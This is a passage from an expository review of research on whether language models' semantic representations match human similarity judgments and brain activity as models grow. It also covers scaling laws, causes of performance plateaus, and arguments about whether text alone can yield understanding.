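exp(*s*₁₂) / (exp(*s*₁₂) + exp(*s*₁₃) + exp(*s*₂₃))

If lion and crow have a similarity of 3, and each has a similarity of 1 to banjo, the formula predicts that people reject the banjo 79% of the time. A program adjusts all the lists until such predictions fit the recorded answers, with a penalty that pushes most entries towards zero. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) uses the published map, which has 66 numbers per object, as its standard of comparison.

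In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) built similar maps for 77 open models. They chose 128 of the objects and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was more similar to a third. A program then placed the objects in a 30-dimensional space so that those the model had judged similar lay close together. In theory, placing *n* objects in *d* dimensions takes about *n* × *d* × log₂ *n* answers, which here is 128 × 30 × 7 = 26,880.

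Only the distances on such a map have meaning, so the researchers rotated, resized and shifted each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible. To calculate the score, *R*², they divided the total squared distance remaining between matching points by the total squared spread of the human points, then subtracted the result from 1. The score is 1 if the maps coincide and 0 if the model's map is no better than putting every object in the centre.

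People and models did slightly different tasks. The people saw pictures and picked the odd one out, while the models read names and chose between two options. Studdiford and colleagues found that the two forms of question produce similar maps, but pictures may still draw more attention to colour and shape.

### Size, training text and instruction tuning

The 77 models ranged from 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Studdiford and colleagues first related each feature of the models to the score separately, then put all the features into one regression. These are the main results:

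| Feature of the model | Correlation with the score | With other features held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Tuned models scored higher | Strongest predictor, adding 0.13 |
| Numbers used to represent each token | 0.54 | Higher score |
| Parameter count | 0.45 | No significant effect |
| Number of layers | 0.41 | No significant effect |
| Longest text the model can take in | 0.35 | Higher score |
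| Number of training tokens | 0.33 | No significant effect |

The paper concludes that parameter count has limited influence. But its regression controls for the number of layers and the width (how many numbers the model uses to represent each token), which largely determine parameter count. The result therefore suggests an effect of size, with wider models agreeing better with people.

The correlation with training tokens means the amount of text accounts for about 11% of the variation in scores. Even that may not be an effect of the amount of text, because newer models, which tend to have more training text, also tend to have better text and more post-training. The study compares different models instead of following one through training, so it can't show whether agreement saturates. It gives scores from two stages of pretraining for only one model, the 3-billion-parameter Instella, which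 rose from 0.106 after the first stage to 0.241 at the end.

For four models, the researchers could also measure the score after each stage of post-training: imitation of good answers, training to favour the better of two answers, and reinforcement learning on answers that software can check.

| Model | Pretraining only | Imitation | Preferences | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella, 3 billion parameters | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
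| OLMo, 7 billion | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| OLMo, 13 billion | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |

All four models ended closer to the human map than they began, though not every stage helped. The larger OLMo model scored higher than the smaller one throughout. Even the best score in the table leaves more than half of the variation in the human map unexplained.

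General ability doesn't guarantee a high score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that do much worse on standard benchmarks. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored high for its size. The test may suit word vectors because it uses names of concrete objects without context. Language models also did better on concrete words than on words with several meanings, and better on furniture and containers than on animals and food.

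### What a model has learned and what it can express

All these scores come from prompted answers, which can understate what a model has learned, especially without instruction tuning.

*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) measured internal knowledge and prompted answers separately in 32 models with up to 9 billion parameters. For each of 2,539 word triplets, at least 17 people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. To test what a model had learned, the researchers checked which of the two words had the higher cosine similarity to the third, using each layer's vectors. To test what it could express, they asked the instruction-tuned models the same question in a prompt.

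The table shows how often each model matched the majority of people, where guessing would score 50%. The figures for internal states come from each model's best layer.

| Model | Parameters | Internal states, pretraining only | Internal states, instruction-tuned | Answers, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 66% | 80% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 67% | 78% | 57% |
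| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 67% | 79% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 66% | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 78% | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 80% | 81% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 81% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 77% | 79% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 77% | 82% | 83% |

The smallest models' internal states matched people's judgments about as well as the largest models' did, but the models' answers improved steeply with size. The 1-billion-parameter Llama gave a valid answer 99% of the time but agreed with people no more often than chance. The pretrained model that best matched people, at 82%, was an OpenELM model with only 450 million parameters. Its instruction-tuned version never gave a valid answer.

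Choosing the best layer inflates the internal scores a little. With this many triplets, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Picking the best of a hundred equally good, independent layers would add about 2 points, far less than the 32-point gap in the smallest Llama.

So a larger model that answers triplet questions more as people do may not have learned more about the concepts, but may only be better at using what a smaller model also contains. Instruction tuning seems to do more than improve the answers, because it also raised the Qwen models' internal scores by 11 to 14 points. But a few very large internal values can dominate a cosine, so the pretrained Qwen models may contain information that this measure misses.

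A typical person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, but as with word similarity, a model can score higher than that. Some of the remaining errors arise because the question doesn't specify what kind of closeness counts. Asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer to "cat", most people chose "meow", while the internal states of every pretrained model placed "rat" closer. Word vectors tend to make the opposite error, overrating the similarity of things that merely go together. Models of all sizes were also poor at predicting how divided people were on a triplet.

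### Which kinds of meaning improve with size?

In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared ratings of 766 nouns and verbs by twenty Mandarin speakers and five language models on ten dimensions of meaning, including movement, space, emotion and social life. They ranked the models by estimated size as GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Because OpenAI doesn't publish its models' sizes, the researchers treated the ranking as a rough guide to capability.

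Higher-ranked models agreed better with the human ratings on eight of the ten dimensions. The exceptions were emotion and animacy (whether something is alive).

The researchers also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields. They then used the word ratings to predict how the listeners' activity followed the storyteller's. Overall, each model's ratings predicted this about as well as the human ratings did. But on every dimension except emotion and causality, the overlap between what a model's ratings and the human ratings contributed to the prediction grew with the model's rank.

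Emotion had the least overlap in all five models, so the lack of improvement there can't be because they had already reached the maximum. Social meaning improved with rank on both measures but remained one of the areas where models and people differed most.

Five models is a small sample for drawing a conclusion about scale. The statistical tests also count each pairing of a model with a rater or listener as a separate observation, which makes the trends look more certain than they are. Hong and colleagues suggest that models do worse on emotion and social meaning because they lack bodily and social experience. If so, we would also expect little improvement on perception and movement, but agreement on both rose with rank.

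Results on figurative language are also uneven. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) had students and models rate 240 sentences on 40 questions, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. They used the ratings to calculate how far apart the sentences were for the students and for each model, then correlated each model's distances with the students'.

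Three Gemma models, with 9, 27 and 31 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement with size. For emotional sentences, the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.31 in the largest. Between the 27- and 31-billion models, it rose from 0.59 to 0.71 for sarcasm and from 0.43 to 0.69 for recent slang. These two models are nearly the same size but belong to different generations, so changes in training are a more likely cause than scale. Each correlation is based on only 20 sentences.

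### Who did what to whom

Sentence meaning also depends on which noun is the agent and which is the patient. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) started with 94 sentences like "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each with a passive version that means the same ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and with an active version that reverses the roles ("The author saved the lawyer").

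People rated the two sentences with the same meaning as more similar than the two with the same grammar, which describe opposite events. In all four models tested, the internal states were closer for the two sentences with the same grammar. The models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 2 and Persimmon, with 7 and 8 billion. None had any post-training. This pattern was slightly less consistent in Llama 2 than in BERT, but it held despite Llama 2's greater size and 2 trillion tokens of training text.

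The models had learned the roles to some extent. In a second experiment, Denning and colleagues trained classifiers to tell whether two sentences gave their nouns the same roles, using 12 sentence structures so that no simple cue would work. Classifiers that used a layer's internal states were mostly less than 60% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. But one that used a single attention head in BERT was 79% accurate. For comparison, about 70% of people rated sentences with matching roles as more similar than sentences with reversed roles.

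BERT therefore encodes the roles, but they have little effect on its overall representation of a sentence. That may be enough for predicting words, since similar words can follow whether the lawyer saved the author or the author saved the lawyer. The researchers couldn't run the same test on attention in the other three models, in which a word's representation can't include information from later words.

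### Predicting brain activity

Researchers can also compare a model's internal states with brain scans. They run a story through the model, fit a regression that predicts a listener's brain activity from the model's internal states, and test the predictions on an unseen part of the story or on another story. Surprisal, by contrast, reduces the model's output to one number per word.

In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted the brain scans of nine people about as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion did worse. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the average difference between the 3-billion and 14-billion models was zero. With only nine people, however, the study could have missed a difference of a few hundredths.

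The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model had already reached 92% of the estimated limit, which is based on how well other people's scans predict a person's own. The plateau may therefore be partly due to the test, which leaves little room for higher scores.

Larger models also have an advantage in such tests because they give the regression more numbers to use. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues removed this advantage in *From Language to Cognition* (2025) by taking the same number of units from each of eight Pythia models. Size then no longer reliably predicted how well a model matched the brain's language network, a group of areas that respond to language but hardly at all to arithmetic or music.

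They also followed the models through 34 checkpoints. At every model size, the match peaked at about 2 to 8 billion tokens and then levelled off or declined. Unlike the Qwen result, this plateau was well below the estimated limit. In the same model family, the fit to reading times peaked at about 2 billion tokens. Accuracy on grammar tests levelled off at around 4 billion, while accuracy on tests of knowledge and reasoning kept rising. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the language network mainly handles the form of language. If so, a model could keep learning about the world without matching that network any better.

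Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, looked separately at the left half of the brain, which is dominant for language in most people, and the right half. They tested ten checkpoints of OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, on brain scans of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince*. After about 10 billion tokens of training, the model began to predict activity clearly better in the left half than in the right. Its scores on grammar tests rose at about the same time, and it began to write well-formed prose between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Its scores on arithmetic, knowledge and reasoning followed different curves.

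A match in timing is weak evidence by itself, as with bigrams and reading times. The results in French and Chinese are more convincing. OLMo 2 had much less training text in those languages and learned their grammar later, and the difference between the two halves of the brain also appeared later.

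## Is the corpus, the model or the test to blame when scores stop rising?

In the Pythia models, the match to brain activity stopped improving after a few billion tokens, while scores on knowledge tests kept rising. Knowing how much the models could still learn from their text at that point helps explain such a plateau. A simple formula estimates this for the training task.

### What the scaling law predicts

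A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The most widely used version comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs in 2022 and tested it by building a model called Chinchilla:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited text, since even a perfect model can't predict exactly what someone will write next. *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of text.

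Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original constants fitted the runs poorly. They read 240 of the runs off a published chart and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that their own fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. They give these values for the data term:

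- At 2 billion tokens: 2,085.43 / (2 × 10⁹)^0.3658 ≈ 0.826
- At 300 billion tokens: 2,085.43 / (3 × 10¹¹)^0.3658 ≈ 0.132

The original constants would give 0.92 and 0.22, leaving more to gain from extra text after a long run. The next table applies the corrected formula to three of the Pythia sizes:

| Parameters | Size term | Loss at 2 billion tokens | Loss at 300 billion | Loss with unlimited text |
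|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.90 | 3.54 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| 1 billion | 0.36 | 3.00 | 2.31 | 2.17 |
| 12 billion | 0.15 | 2.79 | 2.10 | 1.97 |

These figures are only a rough guide to Pythia, because the constants come from a different corpus and the original runs started at 5 billion tokens. Going from 2 to 300 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.69 at every model size, which halves the perplexity. By this estimate, the models still had much to learn when their fit to reading times peaked at the start of that range.

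The formula can also indicate when a model is too small for its data. It predicts that, at 300 billion tokens, ten times as much text would lower the smallest model's loss by only 0.08, while ten times as many parameters would lower it by 0.50. For a fixed amount of computation, the predicted loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found to hold under three ways of counting parameters. The smallest Pythia in the table was trained on more than 4,000 tokens per parameter.

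The formula is least accurate when a model has very little text or a great deal of it for its size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) attribute this in *Skaling* to the assumption that size and text contribute separately. In real runs, increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. Their version of the formula raises the sum of the last two terms to a power, which reduced prediction errors on larger runs by a factor of about 1.5 to 3 in most comparisons.

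In both versions, more text never raises the predicted loss. If a test score falls by more than chance could explain, the cause must be something the formulas leave out, such as repeated text or a test that measures something other than how well the model predicts the corpus.

### Why a lower loss need not bring a higher score

Loss is an average over all tokens, while a test of meaning may depend on very few of them. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on knowing who did what to whom, and the probability the model assigns to the right word in those cases drops from 0.5 to 0.05. The average loss rises by ln(10)/1,000, or 0.0023. That is about a three-hundredth of the improvement in loss between 2 billion and 300 billion training tokens, so nobody would notice it in the loss curve.

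Multiple-choice scores also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. A model might give the right answer a probability of 0.02 and a wrong one 0.01, and further training might raise these to 0.04 and 0.05. The model now predicts the right answer better but chooses the wrong one.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the others either got worse, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, were very noisy or showed no trend.

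Models may still have improved on the other 61%, because a noisy rise or a sudden jump also counts as unpredictable. Some of the irregular curves depended on the setup. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, scores went up and down in the earlier study but improved steadily in another that offered more answer choices and differed in other details. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

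The text used to measure loss can change which training corpus appears better. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, which asks questions about a passage, to compare models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models scored higher than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text, but lower than C4 models with the same loss on computer code.

Krajewski and colleagues were more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They modelled accuracy itself with the formula −log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is accuracy corrected for guessing and *C* is the amount of training computation. From smaller runs, they predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times as large, with an average error of 2 percentage points. But these were popular benchmarks on which models were known to improve, and the researchers fitted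 the formula only to scores at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores vary more.

Loss is a better guide when the training text stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same corpus to the same loss have similar abilities, even if their size and design differ. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), average accuracy on five tests followed a single curve against loss across every model size and every method tested for stretching a limited corpus.

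The rule is not exact, though. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two models trained on the same 250 billion tokens, and the one with clearly lower loss did slightly worse on tasks. *Nexus* (2026) introduces a training method that improves task scores with almost no change in loss. Small models also give noisy results. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a loss difference of 0.05 between 150-million-parameter models corresponded to only 1 or 2 points of average accuracy, and scores on single tests varied too much to rank the methods.

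Loss is a much weaker predictor of test scores across models with different corpora and post-training. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text. This ranking had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36 with the models' rankings on six hard tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. Rankings based on how well the models predicted each step of worked solutions to the test problems reached 0.81.

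Nearly all of these tests have answer keys, so they can't show whether lower loss also brings a model closer to human ratings or reading times, where the only correct answer is what people do.

### Three problems that people call overfitting

A model can memorise its training sample. It then gets better at predicting passages it was trained on but worse at predicting new ones from the same source. Repeated text makes this more likely.

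A model can also specialise to its corpus. It keeps getting better at predicting new passages from the same source, which is the usual measure of learning. But if human judgments differ from the patterns in the corpus, fitting the corpus more closely can eventually make the model match those judgments less well.

Saturation can also mean that the test's questions or ratings were in the model's training text. This usually raises scores on the published items without improving performance on new ones. It can also distort comparisons over time, since newer models are more likely to have trained on a well-known test or on similar questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which such training made improvement with scale look more predictable.

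Held-out perplexity rises when a model memorises and keeps falling when the model specialises, so it helps to distinguish the two. Pythia's perplexity on the reading passages kept falling after the fit to reading times had peaked. This suggests specialisation, as does the rare-word explanation.

Memorising is also unlikely to explain the decline in thematic-fit scores, since the networks went through the smaller samples more times but scored lower on Padó when trained on the larger ones.

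### How specialisation alone can cause a rise and then a fall

Suppose a sentence has two possible endings, A and B. People choose A with probability 0.7, but A appears 90% of the time in the corpus. The model starts by giving A a probability of 0.5 and moves towards 0.9 as it learns from the corpus.

We can measure its distance from either target with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the target gives A a probability of *p* and the model gives it *q*, the divergence is

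*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

It is zero when the two match. With natural logarithms, the unit is called a nat.

| Model's probability for A | Divergence from people (*p* = 0.7) | Divergence from the corpus (*p* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 | 0.022 | 0.226 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.116 |
| 0.8 | 0.028 | 0.037 |
| 0.9 | 0.154 | 0 |

The model gets closer to the corpus at every step. It also gets closer to people until it reaches 0.7, then moves away and ends up further from them than it started. It has lost no information, and a researcher who knew about the gap could correct its answers.

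The shape of the curve depends on how often people choose A. If they chose it 95% of the time, the model's divergence from people would fall from 0.495 to 0.017 and stop there, which would look like an ordinary plateau. If they chose it only 30% of the time, the divergence would rise throughout.

Whether scores decline also depends on the scoring method. A test scored only on which ending is more likely would show no decline, because the model gives A the higher probability at every point after the start. This may be one reason benchmarks with answer keys often keep improving while measures of human-likeness get worse.

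A rank correlation falls only if the model puts items in a different order. Suppose people rate one item 0.8 and another 0.7, while the corpus values are 0.85 and 0.9. A model that learns the first item faster, perhaps because it is more common, might at first score them 0.75 and 0.65, in the same order as people do, and then end at 0.85 and 0.9, with the order reversed. For specialisation to explain the Padó decline, something like this would have to happen to many pairs of items.

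The example shows that a mismatch between corpus and people is enough to cause a peak. To find out whether a mismatch caused a particular peak, researchers would have to change the corpus and see whether the peak moved or disappeared.

### Repeating the same text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the scaling law to repeated text. They replaced the number of tokens with an effective number that grows more slowly:

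*D*′ = *U* + 15*U*(1 − e^(−*r*/15))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens in the corpus, and *r* is the number of passes after the first. The constant 15 was estimated from 182 training runs. By this formula, 4 passes over the corpus are worth as much as a single pass over fresh text 3.7 times its size. For 16 passes the figure is 10.5 times, and for 40 it is 14.9. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

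The formula predicts a plateau but never the decline that too many passes can cause. Muennighoff and colleagues had runs with 44 passes in which the loss started to rise partway through. Chai and Xiong compared many of their repeated runs with a single pass over the same text, and about a quarter of those repeated runs ended with a higher loss.

Chai and Xiong also estimated the cost of using repeated text instead of the same amount of fresh text. The extra loss, in bits per byte of text, was about

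0.0203 × ((*R* − 1) × *N*/*U*)^1.07

where *R* is the total number of passes and *N* counts all the model's parameters. With 300 million parameters and 1 billion distinct tokens, the extra loss is about 0.025 after 5 passes and 0.10 after 16. Doubling the model's size roughly doubles the cost.

The order of repetition also matters. When the researchers repeated each part of the corpus several times before moving on, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the model, the text and the number of passes stayed the same. A study that reports only the number of tokens and passes therefore omits a factor that can cause a plateau.

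Better training can remove some plateaus of this kind. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), models trained on only 200 million tokens of text gained little from being larger under the standard method. With stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training sample too closely, accuracy on three sets of science and everyday-physics questions rose smoothly with model size. The researchers chose their methods by held-out loss and didn't look at these questions until the end, so they can't have tuned the methods to the test.

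Repetition can't explain the reading-time peak, because Pythia reached it early in its first pass through the corpus.

### Choosing different text instead of more

The clearest case of a plateau caused by the corpus comes from a Portuguese experiment. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) started with Llama 2, which had been trained on very little Portuguese. They trained one copy on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese web text and another on two passes through the 10 billion tokens that a classifier had marked as educational or scientific. They trained a third on 20 billion tokens chosen at random, and ran the same comparison with a smaller model.

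The table gives average scores on more than 40 Portuguese tasks, converted to a common scale:

| Training text | Tokens processed | 7 billion parameters | 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 20 billion | 32.9 | 13.0 |
| Unfiltered | 100 billion | 34.6 | 14.4 |
| Educational | 20 billion | 37.6 | 13.7 |

The larger model's score levelled off after about 80 billion tokens of unfiltered text. Taken alone, this could have meant that the model was too small or that the test had reached its ceiling. But the same model scored higher on the same test with a fifth as much training on different text, so neither explanation can be right. (The paper also gives the best score as 36.3, which would still support this conclusion.)

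The smaller model scored slightly higher with the filtered text than with the same amount of unfiltered text, and slightly lower than with five times as much unfiltered text. Almeida and colleagues suggest that a model needs enough capacity to benefit from selected text. But they report no repeated runs, and differences of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

The filter may have helped partly by making the training text more like the test. Compared with the full unfiltered run, the larger model gained 8.9 points on general knowledge and 7.8 on exam questions, but only 0.2 on common sense and 0.04 on text understanding. Changing the text can therefore end a plateau in the average score, but this experiment gives little reason to expect the same for tests of meaning.

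Muennighoff and colleagues also found that filtering helped mainly when the original text was noisy. When text was scarce, adding computer code worked about as well as doubling the number of tokens, even though they tested the models only on tasks in ordinary language.

### Long pretraining can make later training harder

Some declines appear only after post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining text had improved the model on every task they tested.

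After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. A larger OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

The researchers think that long pretraining makes a model fragile. They trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to each model's parameters. The damage grew with the amount of pretraining, until it outweighed what the model had gained from the extra text.

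The amount of text may not be the cause. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) found that lowering the learning rate late in pretraining, which shrinks the updates, makes a model more sensitive to small changes in its parameters. SmolLM3's learning rate stayed constant until a final stage. When the rate began to fall, the loss of ability after fine-tuning suddenly grew.

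Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. The small models in the earlier study also complicate their account. All of them finished with a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more text were more fragile. But a longer run makes more updates at low learning rates, so that experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more text from the effect of the learning rate.

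Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, changed the learning rate while keeping the text the same. An 8-billion-parameter model pretrained without lowering the rate had a loss 0.127 higher than with the best conventional schedule, but after fine-tuning its average score was 1.1 points higher than that of the best conventionally trained model. With 1 billion parameters, the loss was 0.071 higher and the score after fine-tuning was 0.3 points higher.

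*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found similar reversals by changing only the strength of weight decay, which keeps parameters small. In three of five groups of models, some models with lower pretraining loss did worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than others with higher loss.

Fragility can't explain the declining scores on tests of thematic fit or reading times, because the researchers tested those models without fine-tuning them. It could affect tests that use instruction-tuned models, such as prompted questions about which concepts are alike. Scores on those tests might fall because of how pretraining and post-training interact, even if the pretrained model had kept learning.

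### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can act at once, and most studies vary only one or two of them. For English reading times, no study seems to have compared large models trained on web text with large models trained on the same amount of conversation. For thematic fit, the most useful next steps would be to train a larger network and report held-out perplexity.

| Cause | Pattern it predicts | Experiment that would isolate it |
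|---|---|---|
| Model too small | Loss and score both level off, and they do so earlier in smaller models | Train a larger model on the same text |
| Memorising repeated text | Loss keeps falling on the training text but rises on new text from the same source | Replace the repeated text with fresh text from the same source, keeping the number of updates the same |
| Specialisation to the corpus | Held-out loss keeps falling while the match to people peaks and declines | Train the same model on an equal amount of text closer to the human judgments |
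| Information missing from the corpus | Held-out loss keeps falling while the score stays flat, even in larger models | Replace part of the corpus with text that contains the information |
| Test seen in training | Scores are higher on published items than on equally hard new ones | Remove the test from the corpus and retrain, or write new items |
| Ceiling in the test | Different models level off at the same score, near the limit set by raters or the answer key | Collect more ratings or correct the key, then score the same models again |
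| Poor way of asking | Prompted answers stay flat while sentence probabilities or internal states improve | Test the same checkpoints in several ways |
| Fragility after long pretraining | The pretrained model improves while its fine-tuned version gets worse | Vary the amount of text and the learning-rate schedule separately, then fine-tune every model in the same way |

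## Do plateaus show that text alone cannot yield understanding?

Better training, a better test or different text can remove most of the causes in that table. But if some part of meaning never appears in text, a model could not learn it from any amount of text. Some researchers believe this is the case and see plateaus as a sign of it. Whether they are right depends on what people mean by the claim that scale alone yields understanding.

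### Three claims about scale

One claim is that scores on every test of meaning improve with more training text. A single well-measured decline refutes this, and there are several, such as Pythia's falling scores on TruthfulQA. No finite experiment could refute the weaker claim that scores would eventually recover with still more text.

Another claim is that, with enough text, a model can use language as well as a competent speaker. To refute this, researchers would need to find a task that ordinary speakers can do but text-only models keep failing as both the models and their corpora grow. They would also need to show that the models improve on the task once they receive some other kind of information. A low score or a plateau in a small model doesn't refute the claim alone.

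The most demanding claim, about human-like meaning, is that enough text makes a model represent meaning as people do. To refute it, researchers need to find a difference between models and people, whatever its cause, that persists as models train on more text. The test must also leave room for higher scores. A model could use words faultlessly and still organise concepts differently from people, so this claim can be false even if the competence claim is true.

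A result can therefore count against one claim but not another. The Pythia models' fit to human reading times fell because the models became better than readers at predicting rare words. This is evidence against the claim that the models predict words as people do, but it hardly shows that they lack competence.

### Can missing grounding explain a plateau?

Muthupari and colleagues suspected that a lack of grounding limited their thematic-fit network. If they are right, a network that learns only from text cannot fully match the human ratings, however large its corpus.

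Grounding probably matters more for some items than for others. Handling knives may help people judge whether a knife suits cutting, but that kind of experience can't help much with the Padó question of how common it is for an analyst to tell something.

Even if text leaves something out, we can't predict from that where scores will stop rising. GPT-4 Turbo later did much better than the network on three sets of thematic-fit ratings, so the network's plateau was well below what a language model can reach. But the original GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, so this result doesn't prove that text alone is enough.

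The direct test would be to train the same network with and without pictures or video of the events. Muthupari and colleagues call this promising but didn't attempt it.

### The argument from form and meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the more general argument that a model trained only to predict text can't learn meaning, whatever its scores. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between these forms and something outside language, the speaker's communicative intent, or what the speaker wants to get across. To understand an utterance is to work out the intent behind it. A language model's training data contains only forms, which Bender and Koller argue carry too little information for a model to learn the relation.

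They illustrate this with a story about two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages over an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns to predict one speaker's replies so well that it can cut the cable and take that speaker's place. Small talk goes smoothly, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only send vague praise, because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are. When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help.

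Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" One bad answer from a 2019 model can't show that more text wouldn't help. The octopus has read mostly chat about daily life, while a web corpus contains a lot about bears, weapons and how to build things. The story is more convincing about reference, the link between a word and the things it stands for. An octopus that has never seen a coconut couldn't pick one out from a pile of objects, however much it had read.

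Plateaus are little evidence for or against the claim that text alone cannot yield understanding. By Bender and Koller's definition, a text-only model could improve on every written test and still understand nothing. They do predict that its use of language will eventually diverge from that of a grounded speaker, but they don't specify on which tests or after how much text.

### What proofs show about learning from text

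Bender and Koller also imagine a model trained on all the valid Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub but never shown a program running, and ask whether it could learn what the programs do. Critics pointed out that code often includes its own tests. A programmer who sets x to 3 may add a line asserting that x equals 3. Programmers expect their tests to pass, so such lines show what expressions mean.

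Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, examined whether clues of this kind are enough. They imagined a learner that can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than a real corpus would offer. The learner succeeds if its representations of expressions always allow a simple procedure to identify which ones are equal.

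The learner can do this if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic. To find the meaning of "2+6", it checks all possible strings in a fixed order, starting with the shortest, until it reaches one with the same value. For both "2+6" and "4+4", the search stops at "8". The position of "8" in this order can then represent the meaning of both.

The method can fail when the value of an expression depends on its context. In the paper's example, a short program checks whether a number *n* is less than a secret number *M*, which may be infinite. The learner can query the result for any particular *n*, and if *M* is infinite, the result is always true. But if the learner stops after querying numbers up to 1,000, it can't distinguish an infinite *M* from an *M* of 1,001, for which the result is false for every *n* from 1,001 upwards. However many queries the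 learner makes, it will be wrong for some value of *M*.

The proof rules out perfect learning of certain unlimited languages from this kind of clue, but it doesn't predict a plateau on any ordinary test. Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar limit to apply. Their definition of success allows no errors in any context, a standard no human speaker meets. They note that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find *M* by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for numbers up to a million.

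### Does meaning require reference?

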